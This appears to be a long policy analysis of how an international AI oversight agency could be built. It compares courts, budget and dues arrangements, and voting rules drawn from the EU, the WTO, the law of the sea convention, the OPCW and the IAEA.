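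The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, after the ICJ agreed to hear Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The People's Republic of China refused in 1972 to recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever accepted. Even the British declaration excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also consent. Britain added that exclusion after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, and any government could draft a similar one for AI.

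France and the United States could leave the ICJ's general jurisdiction and remain in the UN, but an EU member can leave the Court of Justice's jurisdiction only by leaving the EU, and with it the single market and the budget.

For an AI agency, a clause in its own treaty sending disputes to the ICJ is more realistic than general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The United States has agreed to many such clauses, including the one that allowed Mexico to sue over José Ernesto Medellín and the other prisoners. But it withdrew from that agreement in March 2005, less than a year after losing. China usually enters a reservation against such clauses.

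Only states can be parties at the ICJ, so neither the agency nor a developer could sue there. The UN can authorise an agency to ask for an advisory opinion, which is not normally binding. A treaty can oblige its members to accept the opinion as decisive, as the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does. China joined that convention with a reservation against that clause.

### Rivals that have accepted a court

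Despite this record, great powers have submitted to compulsory adjudication by outsiders in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since 1995, any WTO member has been able to bring another before a panel, and the defendant cannot stop the case. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people who served four-year terms.

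The United States and China both lost important cases there and complied. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted them the next month as the EU prepared to retaliate. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and it abolished the export quotas at the start of 2015. The two countries accepted the system as part of a bargain that opened foreign markets to their exporters. They could also bear the sanction, because the winner of a case could at most raise its own trade barriers against the loser.

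China and Russia have accepted compulsory procedures for many maritime disputes too, by ratifying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not ratified it. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag, and detained the 30 crew and activists aboard. The Netherlands went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in exchange for a bond. Russia rejected the tribunal's jurisdiction and boycotted the hearing, but it let the people go under an amnesty and later returned the ship. In 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the claim, about half of what arbitrators had awarded.

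Rivals, then, will sometimes accept a court when the subject is narrow and they get something valuable in return. The convention also allows states to exclude certain disputes, including those over military activities, which probably made it easier to ratify. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same demand for a military exclusion, which could exempt much of what the treaty was meant to cover if governments treated every leading model as a military asset.

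### When the loser refuses

States that have accepted a court's jurisdiction by treaty do not always cooperate when a case is brought against them. In 2013 the Philippines brought China before an arbitral tribunal under the law of the sea convention. China argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over land, which the convention does not cover, and sea boundaries, which China had excluded in 2006. China refused to take part or appoint an arbitrator, so the president of the Hamburg tribunal appointed the remaining arbitrators, as the convention provides. In October 2015 the arbitrators held that they could decide much of the case.

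The arbitrators' award of 12 July 2016 held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources throughout the area inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It also found that Chinese vessels had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China declared the award null and void. Its coast guard has continued to confront Philippine vessels, and in September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, where the arbitrators had found that it unlawfully kept out Filipino fishermen. The convention provides no fine for defying an award, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

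The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, by blocking appointments to it. WTO members make these appointments by consensus, so a single government can stop one. American administrations complained that the body missed its deadlines, created obligations that WTO members had never accepted and treated its past rulings as binding precedent. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, and on 11 December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

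WTO panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal to an appeals body that has no members, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. It had justified the tariffs on national security grounds and said the WTO had no authority to second-guess it. An American government would very likely say the same about an order restricting a leading AI model. China has moved in a similar direction. In 2025 it restricted rare-earth exports again, this time citing national security.

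In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other members set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to take appeals to arbitrators and treat the result as final. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a case against China, whose courts had forbidden owners of telecoms patents to sue in other countries. Four years after rejecting the South China Sea award, China had joined a new compulsory procedure with a major rival, and it later lost a case under it. The United States has not joined the arrangement and is not bound by it.

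To guard against a blocked court, an AI treaty could let an outside official fill vacancies, as in the Philippine case, or keep judges in office until their successors arrive. The EU relies on the second safeguard, because appointing its judges also requires every government's agreement. But no appointment rule would have made China accept the 2016 award. A dispute over whether inspectors gave proper notice looks more like a trade case, and the loser might well comply. An order to stop running a country's most capable model would affect national security, as the South China Sea dispute does, so compliance is much less likely.

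### Weaker substitutes

Under most treaties, other governments decide whether a state has complied. An organisation's political council can declare a breach, as the IAEA's board did over Iran in June 2025. Governments can sometimes impose a penalty too. In April 2021, members of the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Governments can also combine a finding of non-compliance with help. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals, the parties restricted its exports of them, while foreign donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped production in 2000. This approach suits a state that wants to comply but cannot. When a powerful state is unwilling to comply, delegates tend to vote with their allies.

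The council of ICAO, the aviation organisation, is made up of 36 governments and sets standards. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the council also decides disputes that members have not settled by negotiation, and the parties to a dispute may not vote on it. Either side can then appeal to the ICJ or, if the parties agree, to an arbitral tribunal.

The council avoided ruling on the merits of any dispute for decades. Its first such ruling concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case against Russia in 2022, and Russia walked out of the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia appealed to the ICJ that September, and under the convention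 the appeal suspends the council's decision until the court rules.

The finding came almost eleven years after the crash, and the case spent three of those years before the ICAO council. The council's members are diplomats who take instructions from their capitals, so a losing state can always say that it faced a political vote. But the right of appeal to the ICJ matters for an AI treaty, because the United States, China and Russia all accepted it by joining ICAO, although none of them accepts the court's jurisdiction in general. Governments seem willing to accept a court's jurisdiction under a technical treaty even when they refuse to accept it more broadly.

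The Chicago Convention also allows sanctions against companies. If the council decides that an airline is not complying with a final ruling, every member must close its airspace to that airline. An AI treaty could similarly require members to keep a noncompliant developer's model off their markets. This would hurt a company that earns much of its revenue abroad but have little effect on one that serves its own government.

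Arbitration can directly bind a company that has agreed to it. A developer might sign such an agreement in return for a safety certificate it needs to sell abroad. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in some 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce foreign arbitral awards with limited exceptions. Professional sport already works this way. Athletes must accept arbitration to compete, and a developer would need an equally strong reason to sign. In February 2020, for example, the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne banned the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang for eight years over a doping test visit during which his entourage smashed a blood container. Switzerland's highest court set the ban aside because the presiding arbitrator had posted hostile remarks about Chinese people. A new panel then imposed a ban of four years and three months.

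### A restricted model and no court to review the order

Suppose an international agency orders a company to withdraw a model because tests suggest it can help attackers break into hospital networks. The company believes the testers switched off a safeguard that every customer's version has. In the EU, it could ask judges to annul the order and award compensation for its losses. If no court could review the agency's order, the company could only ask the officials who issued it to reconsider.

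The company could not simply sue the agency in its own country, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, at least when they act as regulators. It could sue its own government for carrying out the order, but success would depend on national law and would put the country in breach of the treaty. Otherwise it would have to ask that government to take up its complaint. The US government might listen to a large American developer, but if the company were a start-up or had quarrelled with its government, diplomats might drop the case in exchange for something else.

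Governments would also have reason to worry. Officials in Washington would suspect that Chinese members of the agency had inflated a finding to hold back an American competitor, and officials in Beijing would suspect the reverse. Without independent judges to examine the evidence, neither government could easily show its own companies that an order against them was based on an honest finding.

The agency could lose authority too, as the Security Council did over Kadi. After the judgment in Kadi's favour, governments had to choose between obeying the UN and obeying their courts. The Security Council responded in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from its list of suspected al-Qaeda associates. Since 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote to keep it or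 one of them refers the matter to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012. An AI agency could adopt this procedure without creating a court, but governments would still have the final say.

Even in the EU, judicial review may come too late for an AI developer. Intel waited more than 12 years for its fine to be annulled, and a model can be out of date within a year. A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's order. The developer can ask the court's president to suspend it, but must show serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges normally assume that money can compensate for lost sales. An AI tribunal would need a much faster procedure for the first decision, perhaps like the three-day limit that Euratom's treaty sets when a plant operator turns inspectors away. Its judges would also need a secure way to examine model weights and intelligence reports that the agency could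 not show to the other side.

Governments give up less by accepting a tribunal of this kind than by accepting compulsory jurisdiction over states, because the agency is the defendant. The law of the sea convention created one such tribunal. Under the convention, the International Seabed Authority grants companies contracts to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A contractor can take a dispute with the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whose decisions member states must enforce like judgments of their own highest courts. The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down its regulations, so its power of review is weaker than that of the EU's courts. By mid-2025 no company had brought it a case. China and Russia accepted the Chamber when they ratified the convention, and Chinese companies hold several of the Authority's contracts.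 American companies cannot obtain one under US sponsorship, because the United States has never joined the convention.

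## A common budget

An agency with inspectors and a tribunal would have to pay them every month, including while it was investigating a company from one of the countries that contribute most to its budget. The European Commission can keep paying its staff during such investigations because national governments commit their money to the EU budget years in advance and cannot attach conditions to it case by case.

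### How money reaches the AI Office

The EU's income comes from what its treaties call own resources. The largest by far is a contribution proportional to each country's national income. The others are customs duties, a contribution based on value-added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging. The Council decides the system unanimously, and every member state must then ratify the decision (EUR-Lex, *Article 311*, 2016). The EU may not run a deficit, according to the European Parliament's *The Union's Revenue*.

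The second layer is the multiannual financial framework, which sets spending limits for at least five years and in practice for seven. Under *Article 312*, it also needs unanimity in the Council and the consent of a majority of all members of the European Parliament. The current framework ends in 2027. The deadline for agreeing on the next one is summer 2027, according to a timeline by EBD (2025), a German pro-European network.

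Only the annual budget is free from a national veto, because the Council votes on it by qualified majority. The Commission proposes it each year, and Parliament and the Council agree on it within the framework's limits, according to the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the EU's long-term budget*. This is the stage that matters for hiring, such as the roughly 40 posts that the Commission expects to add in two AI Office units in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

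So even the EU's budget depends on unanimous consent, but the AI Office is protected because funding continues when governments fail to agree. The own resources decision has no end date, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) notes, so the old one applies until every state has accepted a new one. If the framework expires before a new one is agreed, the limits for its final year continue. If the annual budget is late, the Commission can generally spend a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

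The AI Office's funding for outside contracts is less secure than its funding for salaries. Some of it comes from the Digital Europe Programme, whose €1.3 billion work programme for 2025 to 2027 includes implementing the AI Act, according to EUbusiness. Digital Europe expires with the EU's current budget framework, and its successor needs a new law.

### Why a large member state cannot cut off the money

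Germany provides more than a fifth of national contributions to the EU budget, about the same share as the United States provides at the UN. But if the Commission fined a German AI developer, the German government would have no easy way to retaliate through the budget. Its payments are due every month, late payments automatically accrue interest, and the Commission can take Germany to the Court of Justice. The money also goes into a single budget of about €190 billion a year, so Germany cannot withhold only the part that pays for AI supervision. To cut that funding, it would need to persuade other governments and the European Parliament.

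The Commission accused the United Kingdom of letting importers undervalue Chinese clothes and shoes for years, which deprived the EU budget of customs duties. The Court ruled largely for the Commission in March 2022, and the British government paid about £2.3 billion, although the UK had already left the EU.

Governments do have leverage when the EU needs new money. In December 2023 Viktor Orbán blocked a revision of the EU's long-term budget that included €50 billion for Ukraine, and he gave way only in February 2024. A government could try the same over AI enforcement, but it would rarely get the chance, and the other 26 governments would notice its motive.

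### Dues that arrive late or not at all

Most international organisations rely on assessed contributions, membership dues that the organisation sets for each state by formula. They usually follow the UN scale, which reflects national income with discounts for poorer countries. States are legally obliged to pay the dues, and members often set them by majority vote. The OPCW, for example, needs a two-thirds vote to adopt its budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*.

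Collecting the money is harder. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations they opposed. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the UN, which members have to share, but both countries still refused to pay.

The United States pays about 25% of the IAEA's regular budget and China about 20%. Together they owe roughly $250 million a year, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. That implies a regular budget of about $550 million. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) records that in June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and that more than half of its members had not paid. The secretariat had already cut staff benefits.

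The OPCW is a closer match in size for an AI agency. Its members approved €82.9 million in spending for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) set dues at €17.6 million (22%) for the United States and €16.2 million (20.2%) for China. When members adopted the budget, 32 states were in arrears.

Even before the latest shortfall, the OPCW had planned to cut inspections of chemical companies from 241 to 210 for 2026. The United States wanted a budget with no increase for inflation. India objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could have afforded all 241 inspections within that limit.

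By mid-October 2026 the United States had paid only about 20% of its OPCW dues for the year, according to a Washington Post report relayed by ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in late November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told every branch of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) puts the missing dues at about €20 million. If the United States had paid nothing more since mid-October, it owed about €14 million of that.

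Stricker (2026) reports in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had named both the OPCW and the IAEA as bodies that directly advance American security. The reported funding limits therefore do not show that Washington wanted the OPCW to fail. An agency can lose funding because of a wider dispute that has nothing to do with its work.

#### The wider retreat

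The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States must pay 22% and China 20%. At the end of September the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a 1994 American law that caps payments at 25% of the cost, below the 26.15% the UN charges.

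China pays more reliably but often late, which is also a problem because an organisation cannot hire inspectors in March with money that arrives in December. Until 2026 a UN rule made this worse by requiring the secretariat to credit unspent funds back to members, even when the money had never arrived. Secretary-General António Guterres warned in 2025 that the rule could lead to a "race to bankruptcy" (Global Issues, *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). Members have since changed the rule, according to The Manila Times (2026).

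The shortage led to job cuts. China Daily (2025) reported that Guterres proposed cutting 18% of posts for 2026, though members approved a budget about $200 million larger than he had requested. In October 2025 the UN also announced that it would send home about a quarter of its peacekeepers.

American withdrawals have had similar effects. President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025 and out of dozens of other international bodies a year later. The WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, even though its remaining members had agreed to pay 20% more, as Health Policy Watch reported in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*.

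### What testing frontier models costs

Published budgets of national AI security institutes give a rough idea of what an AI agency would need. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best equipped, has had about £66 million a year. It tested more than 30 advanced models in the roughly two years to late 2025. Its total spending averaged about £4.4 million per model tested, but the tests themselves must have cost less, because the budget also covers research and grants.

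Other governments spend far less. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. In 2025 the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million, spread over several years and six areas of work, for outside help with safety testing.

The sums differ so much because "testing" covers very different work. Running a model through existing automated tests is cheap. In 2025, a Princeton-led team ran nine models through nine sets of tasks for about $40,000. Designing new tests, paying specialists to try to defeat a model's safeguards, and measuring in a laboratory whether the model helps novices all cost much more.

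An agency that examined 20 models a year at £2 million to £4.4 million each would spend roughly €45 million to €100 million. This crude estimate leaves out inspections of data centres, but it suggests that serious testing would cost about as much as the whole OPCW, which is very little for the governments concerned.

### One contributor withholds a year's dues

Suppose an AI agency has a budget of €100 million. It spends €70 million on salaries, pensions and buildings, which it cannot reduce within a year, and the other €30 million on computing, outside experts and travel to developers' sites. Its largest contributor then pays nothing for a year.

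| € million | All members pay | Largest contributor owes 22% | Largest contributor owes 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 100 | 78 | 75 |
| Fixed staff and building costs | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Left for computing, experts and travel | 30 | 8 | 5 |

A government that withholds 22% to 25% of the budget would remove 73% to 83% of the money for active work. If fixed costs were €75 million instead of €70 million, only €3 million would be left for that work after a 22% cut, and nothing after a 25% cut. If a second contributor also withheld 20% of the budget, the agency could not cover even €70 million of fixed costs.

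The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has a contributor in this position. The United States is responsible for 22% of members' dues, but by 31 August 2026 it had paid nothing for the year and still owed large sums from earlier years, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). China had paid all of its euro dues and about three-fifths of its dollar dues.

The usual penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights. IAEA members lose their vote once they are more than two years in arrears, a rule The Korea Times credits with preventing long defaults. The record is worse at the World Meteorological Organization, where 37 members had no vote in 2026 and unpaid dues exceeded a full year's assessments, according to the WMO's *Second Quarter 2026 Report on the Financial Situation* (2026). Two years is also a long time in AI, and a government trying to protect its own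 developer might willingly give up its vote.

A reserve would probably help more. The OPCW aims to hold €8 million to €9 million in its working capital fund, about half of one year's American dues. In the example above, an AI agency would need a reserve of at least €25 million, which members could pay in when they joined. That would fund the tests through one year of non-payment, long enough to finish most investigations.

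### Voluntary funds, fees and levies

Voluntary funds are the easiest to set up, but any donor can lawfully stop giving at any time. The OPCW relies mainly on them for its work in Syria, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The UN's climate science panel also depends on voluntary money, and *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that its scientists have warned of a funding crunch. An AI agency funded this way would come to depend on its donors' interests. Governments might, for instance, pay for tests of foreign models but not of their own. The conflict of interest would be worse if AI companies gave the money.

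Fees charged to supervised companies would free the agency from annual budget decisions by governments. The Commission already collects such fees from very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, so an AI agency would do better to base its fee on sales or computing power. Companies can also challenge the fees in court. In September 2025 the General Court annulled those charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act, though it gave the Commission up to a year to correct this.

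The greater danger is dependence on a few large payers. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, provided 12% to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, between 2003 and 2008. The regulator repeatedly found weaknesses in the bank's lending but did little to make the bank fix them before it failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their charter, which gave each regulator a reason to please them. An AI agency would have even fewer companies to charge, so its fees should be compulsory, and a developer should not be able to avoid them by moving to another country.

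A levy on a whole industry spreads the cost more widely. From 1953, the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, taxed coal and steel output directly. Its executive, the High Authority, could set the rate at up to 1% of the average value of production, and needed a two-thirds majority of governments to go higher. It could also charge extra for late payment. No single government could cut off the money, but the High Authority's income depended on the output of the industries it regulated. For AI, a levy of 0.1% on five developers with sales of €20 billion each would raise the €100 million in the example.

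The High Authority could collect its levy because the treaty bound companies directly. New levies are now hard to introduce, even in the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the system of own resources* (2025) included an annual contribution from large companies, which every member state must approve.

An ordinary treaty can come close to the EU's common budget. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds compensate victims of tanker spills with money from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. The companies pay the Funds directly, and member states must require this in their own law. A government could still undermine the system by repealing that law or failing to report which companies owe money. The United States is not a member, and in China the arrangement covers only Hong Kong.

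An AI levy would have the same gap if it applied only where developers are based. Members could instead charge every developer on its sales in their markets, wherever it is based. The levy would then raise money even if the United States or China stayed out, though customers in member countries would probably pay much of it.

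## Deciding by qualified majority

Members would have to vote on the rate of such a levy, and the voting rule would determine whether one government could block it. In the EU, one government could block such a levy, but the AI Act needed only a qualified majority, so a government that opposed the Act would still have had to apply it if it had lost the vote.

### The rule in the EU Council

According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a proposal passes if at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments adopt about 80% of EU laws this way. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the first threshold rises to 72% of member states (20 of 27).

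Blocking a proposal on population grounds also requires at least four opposing states, so three cannot do it alone, however large they are. This mattered for the AI Act because France, Germany and Italy had apparently campaigned to leave foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, to self-regulation, according to Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month*. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, but they would have needed a fourth state to stop the law. The German government agreed to support the Act in January 2024, after one of its coalition parties dropped its objections, and ministers from all 27 states approved the text on 21 May 2024 (Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024)).

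Opponents who fall short of a blocking minority can still ask the Council to postpone the decision and look for a solution, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*. To do so, they need at least 55% of the population, or 55% of the number of states, required to block. States with about a fifth of the EU's population can therefore delay a decision, but not indefinitely.

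A qualified majority differs from other rules used by international bodies. Under unanimity, members vote, and one vote against defeats the proposal. Under consensus, members do not vote, and the chair declares the matter agreed if nobody objects, so a government with mild doubts can keep quiet. A veto lets a particular member stop a decision that has enough votes. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others and can be combined with any threshold.

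The EU's rule combines two of these ideas by counting states equally in the first test and by population in the second. Until 2014, each state had a number of votes that governments had negotiated, with 29 for Germany and 3 for Malta. Any state could still insist on the old rule until 31 March 2017, according to a history of the voting rules by CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

### Where governments vote on AI

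The Council votes on the AI Act and on amendments to it. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), employment and social affairs ministers adopted one such amendment, the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. Ministers for any policy area can adopt a law once the member states' ambassadors have settled it, which helps explain how the amendment passed so quickly.

Governments also vote on the detailed rules that the Commission writes under the Act. They do this in a committee of member states, separate from the AI Board, under Article 98 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure*). The committee follows the procedure in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). A Commission official chairs the committee but cannot vote, and normally sends out the draft at least 14 days before the meeting. The states vote by the same double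 majority as in the Council.

The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority supports it and may not adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it, though it can then return with an amended version or take the original to an appeal committee. Often neither side reaches the threshold, an outcome the regulation calls "no opinion". The Commission may then generally adopt the draft, unless more than half of the states oppose it or it concerns certain subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. A rule on testing dangerous models might well fall under the health and safety exception. The Commission could still take such a rule to the appeal committee, and if there were again no qualified majority either way, it could adopt the rule.

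A group of states large enough to block a law in the Council may be too small to block a Commission measure. In 2018 the appeal committee gave no opinion on any of the 12 drafts it considered on health and consumer policy, and the Commission adopted 11 of them, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The AI committee has been less divided, at least on the 2026 regulation on model evaluations and fines. The Commission says in the regulation's preamble that the committee supported the measure.

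The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold by itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects. The qualified-majority requirement protects the Commission here, because governments that oppose a change must gather enough votes to block it.

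### Five members, counted by population

If an AI agency had a political council of five members (India, China, the EU, the United States and Japan) and used the EU's two tests, it would have to drop the four-state blocking rule. Read literally, that rule would let two members outvote three in so small a council. A decision would need the votes of at least three members, since 55% of five is 2.75, and those members would have to represent at least 65% of the combined population of 3.78 billion, or about 2.46 billion people.

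| Member | Population (billion) | Share of the total | Share left if it alone votes against | Can it block alone? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| India | 1.46 | 38.6% | 61.4% | Yes |
| China | 1.41 | 37.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
| EU | 0.45 | 11.9% | 88.1% | No |
| United States | 0.34 | 9.0% | 91.0% | No |
| Japan | 0.12 | 3.2% | 96.8% | No |

China and India can each block any decision, even if the other four members agree, but the United States cannot block one alone. China, India and Japan together have 79% of the population, so they could bind the United States to a rule that it and the EU both opposed.

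No proposal can pass without both China and India, and together they need only one more vote, from any other member. Japan's vote therefore counts as much as the EU's, although the EU has almost four times as many people. The EU, the United States and Japan can block a proposal only if all three oppose it, which leaves just two members to support it.

These results depend heavily on the 65% threshold, which would give China a veto. At 60%, the other four members could outvote either China or India.

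No American government would accept this council, because the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, would have no veto, while India, which has no leading developer, would have one. An agency could try to avoid this by weighting votes by computing capacity instead of population.

### The same five, counted by computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate relies on customs records and includes chips made in China. The remaining 18% has gone to other countries, some of them outside the council. The United States must therefore hold between 72% and 88% of the five members' combined capacity, and China between 10% and 12%.

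If the council kept the rule that three members must agree but applied the 65% test to computing capacity, the United States would meet the 65% threshold by itself. It could adopt a decision with any two partners, and nothing could pass without it. China and India would both lose their vetoes, and China, like Japan, would need two allies to block an American proposal. If the council dropped the count of members and used capacity alone, the United States could make every decision by itself.

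The EU would hardly gain from the change. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covers 10–20% of the world total, counted computing power equal to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. American dominance is also unlikely to fade soon. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which measures data centres by electrical power, projects that the American share of AI capacity will rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, with China at about 5%.

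China would dispute the figures. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that a Chinese government institute credits China with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States with 31%. On that count, China could again block alone. Whether the United States could also do so would depend on how much capacity the EU, India and Japan had.

A country's share of AI computing capacity depends on the unit of measurement, even within a single dataset. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, because it relies on weaker chips, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, because little information is public. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 make up roughly a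 third of the country's computing power, and Beijing would have to admit to having these chips for them to count toward its votes.

An agency could settle such disputes only by inspecting data centres, and it might need a vote to authorise the inspections. It would also have to decide whether a data centre that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi counts as American or Emirati capacity. Governments would gain votes by building more capacity, even though the agency may want them to slow down.

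Negotiators might compromise by requiring a majority to represent 65% of both population and computing capacity. India, China and the United States would then each have a veto, on Epoch AI's figures. The Montreal Protocol avoids this outcome by requiring separate majorities of developing and other countries, but that works because each group has many members and none is indispensable.

### Why EU governments accept being outvoted

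EU governments accept majority voting partly because they vote on so many subjects. A government that loses on AI this month may win on fisheries or car emissions the next, and ministers often trade concessions between fields. An AI agency would deal with only one subject, so its members could not easily compensate an outvoted government unless the treaty also offered something valuable, such as access to advanced chips.

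The governments also chose the areas in which they could be outvoted. They kept unanimity for taxation, foreign policy, the long-term budget and changes to the treaties, and they left national security outside the EU's powers. Where they accepted majority voting, they still try to agree. In 2008, for instance, the Council took 128 of 147 decisions unanimously. An outvoted state can ask the Court of Justice to annul the law. It can also leave the EU, though Britain's experience has made that look expensive.

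The six founding members of the European Economic Community came close to losing majority voting in 1965. Under the original rules, they had 17 votes in total, and a Commission proposal needed 12 to pass. France had four, so the other five members could outvote it. Many decisions still required unanimity, but the treaty would extend majority voting to more subjects, including farm policy, from January 1966.

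In spring 1965 the Commission proposed a package that would finance the common farm policy, give the Community its own revenue and increase the European Parliament's influence over the budget. President Charles de Gaulle wanted the farm money but not the rest. When talks failed at the end of June, France recalled its ambassador to the Community and stopped attending Council meetings. The "empty chair" crisis lasted seven months.

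France did not leave the Community, and it kept handling routine business in writing. French farmers depended on the common market, and their main union urged members not to vote for de Gaulle in the December 1965 presidential election. He unexpectedly had to face a second round. The other five governments did not want a Community without France.

In January 1966 the six foreign ministers reached the Luxembourg compromise. They agreed that when a decision affected a state's "very important interests", the Council would try to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that discussion must continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement. The compromise did not amend the treaty and had no legal force.

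It still changed how the Council worked. For most of the next two decades, ministers avoided votes even where the treaty allowed them, and proposals could wait for years. The legal rule survived, but governments used it only when they believed the outvoted states would accept the result.

The informal veto weakened in the 1980s. In May 1982 Britain tried to block the annual rise in farm prices to get a better deal on its budget contribution. Belgium, which chaired the meeting, called a vote, and Britain lost. France, whose boycott had produced the compromise, voted with the majority. Governments then agreed in the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, to decide most single-market laws by qualified majority. They had concluded that they would gain more from an open market than they would lose in individual votes.

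Outvoted governments have not always complied. In September 2015 the Council decided to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, although the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the Court of Justice and lost in 2017, but Hungary never took in anyone under the scheme. Even with the EU's court, budget and directly applicable law, the majority could not make Hungary carry out a policy that its government had presented to voters as a threat to national survival.

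The cases suggest that a government will accept being outvoted if membership is worth more to it than any single decision. De Gaulle ended France's boycott because France needed the common market. An American president or Chinese leader who had lost a vote on the most capable AI models would have far less reason to return to an AI agency.

### Voting rules that rivals have accepted

#### The IMF's 85% threshold

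The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each member votes mainly in proportion to its quota, the sum it pays in. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and China and Japan have about 6% each. The IMF can approve a loan with a simple majority of votes, although its board usually works by consensus. Changing the quotas or the IMF's founding treaty requires 85% of the votes, so the United States is the only country that can block such changes alone.

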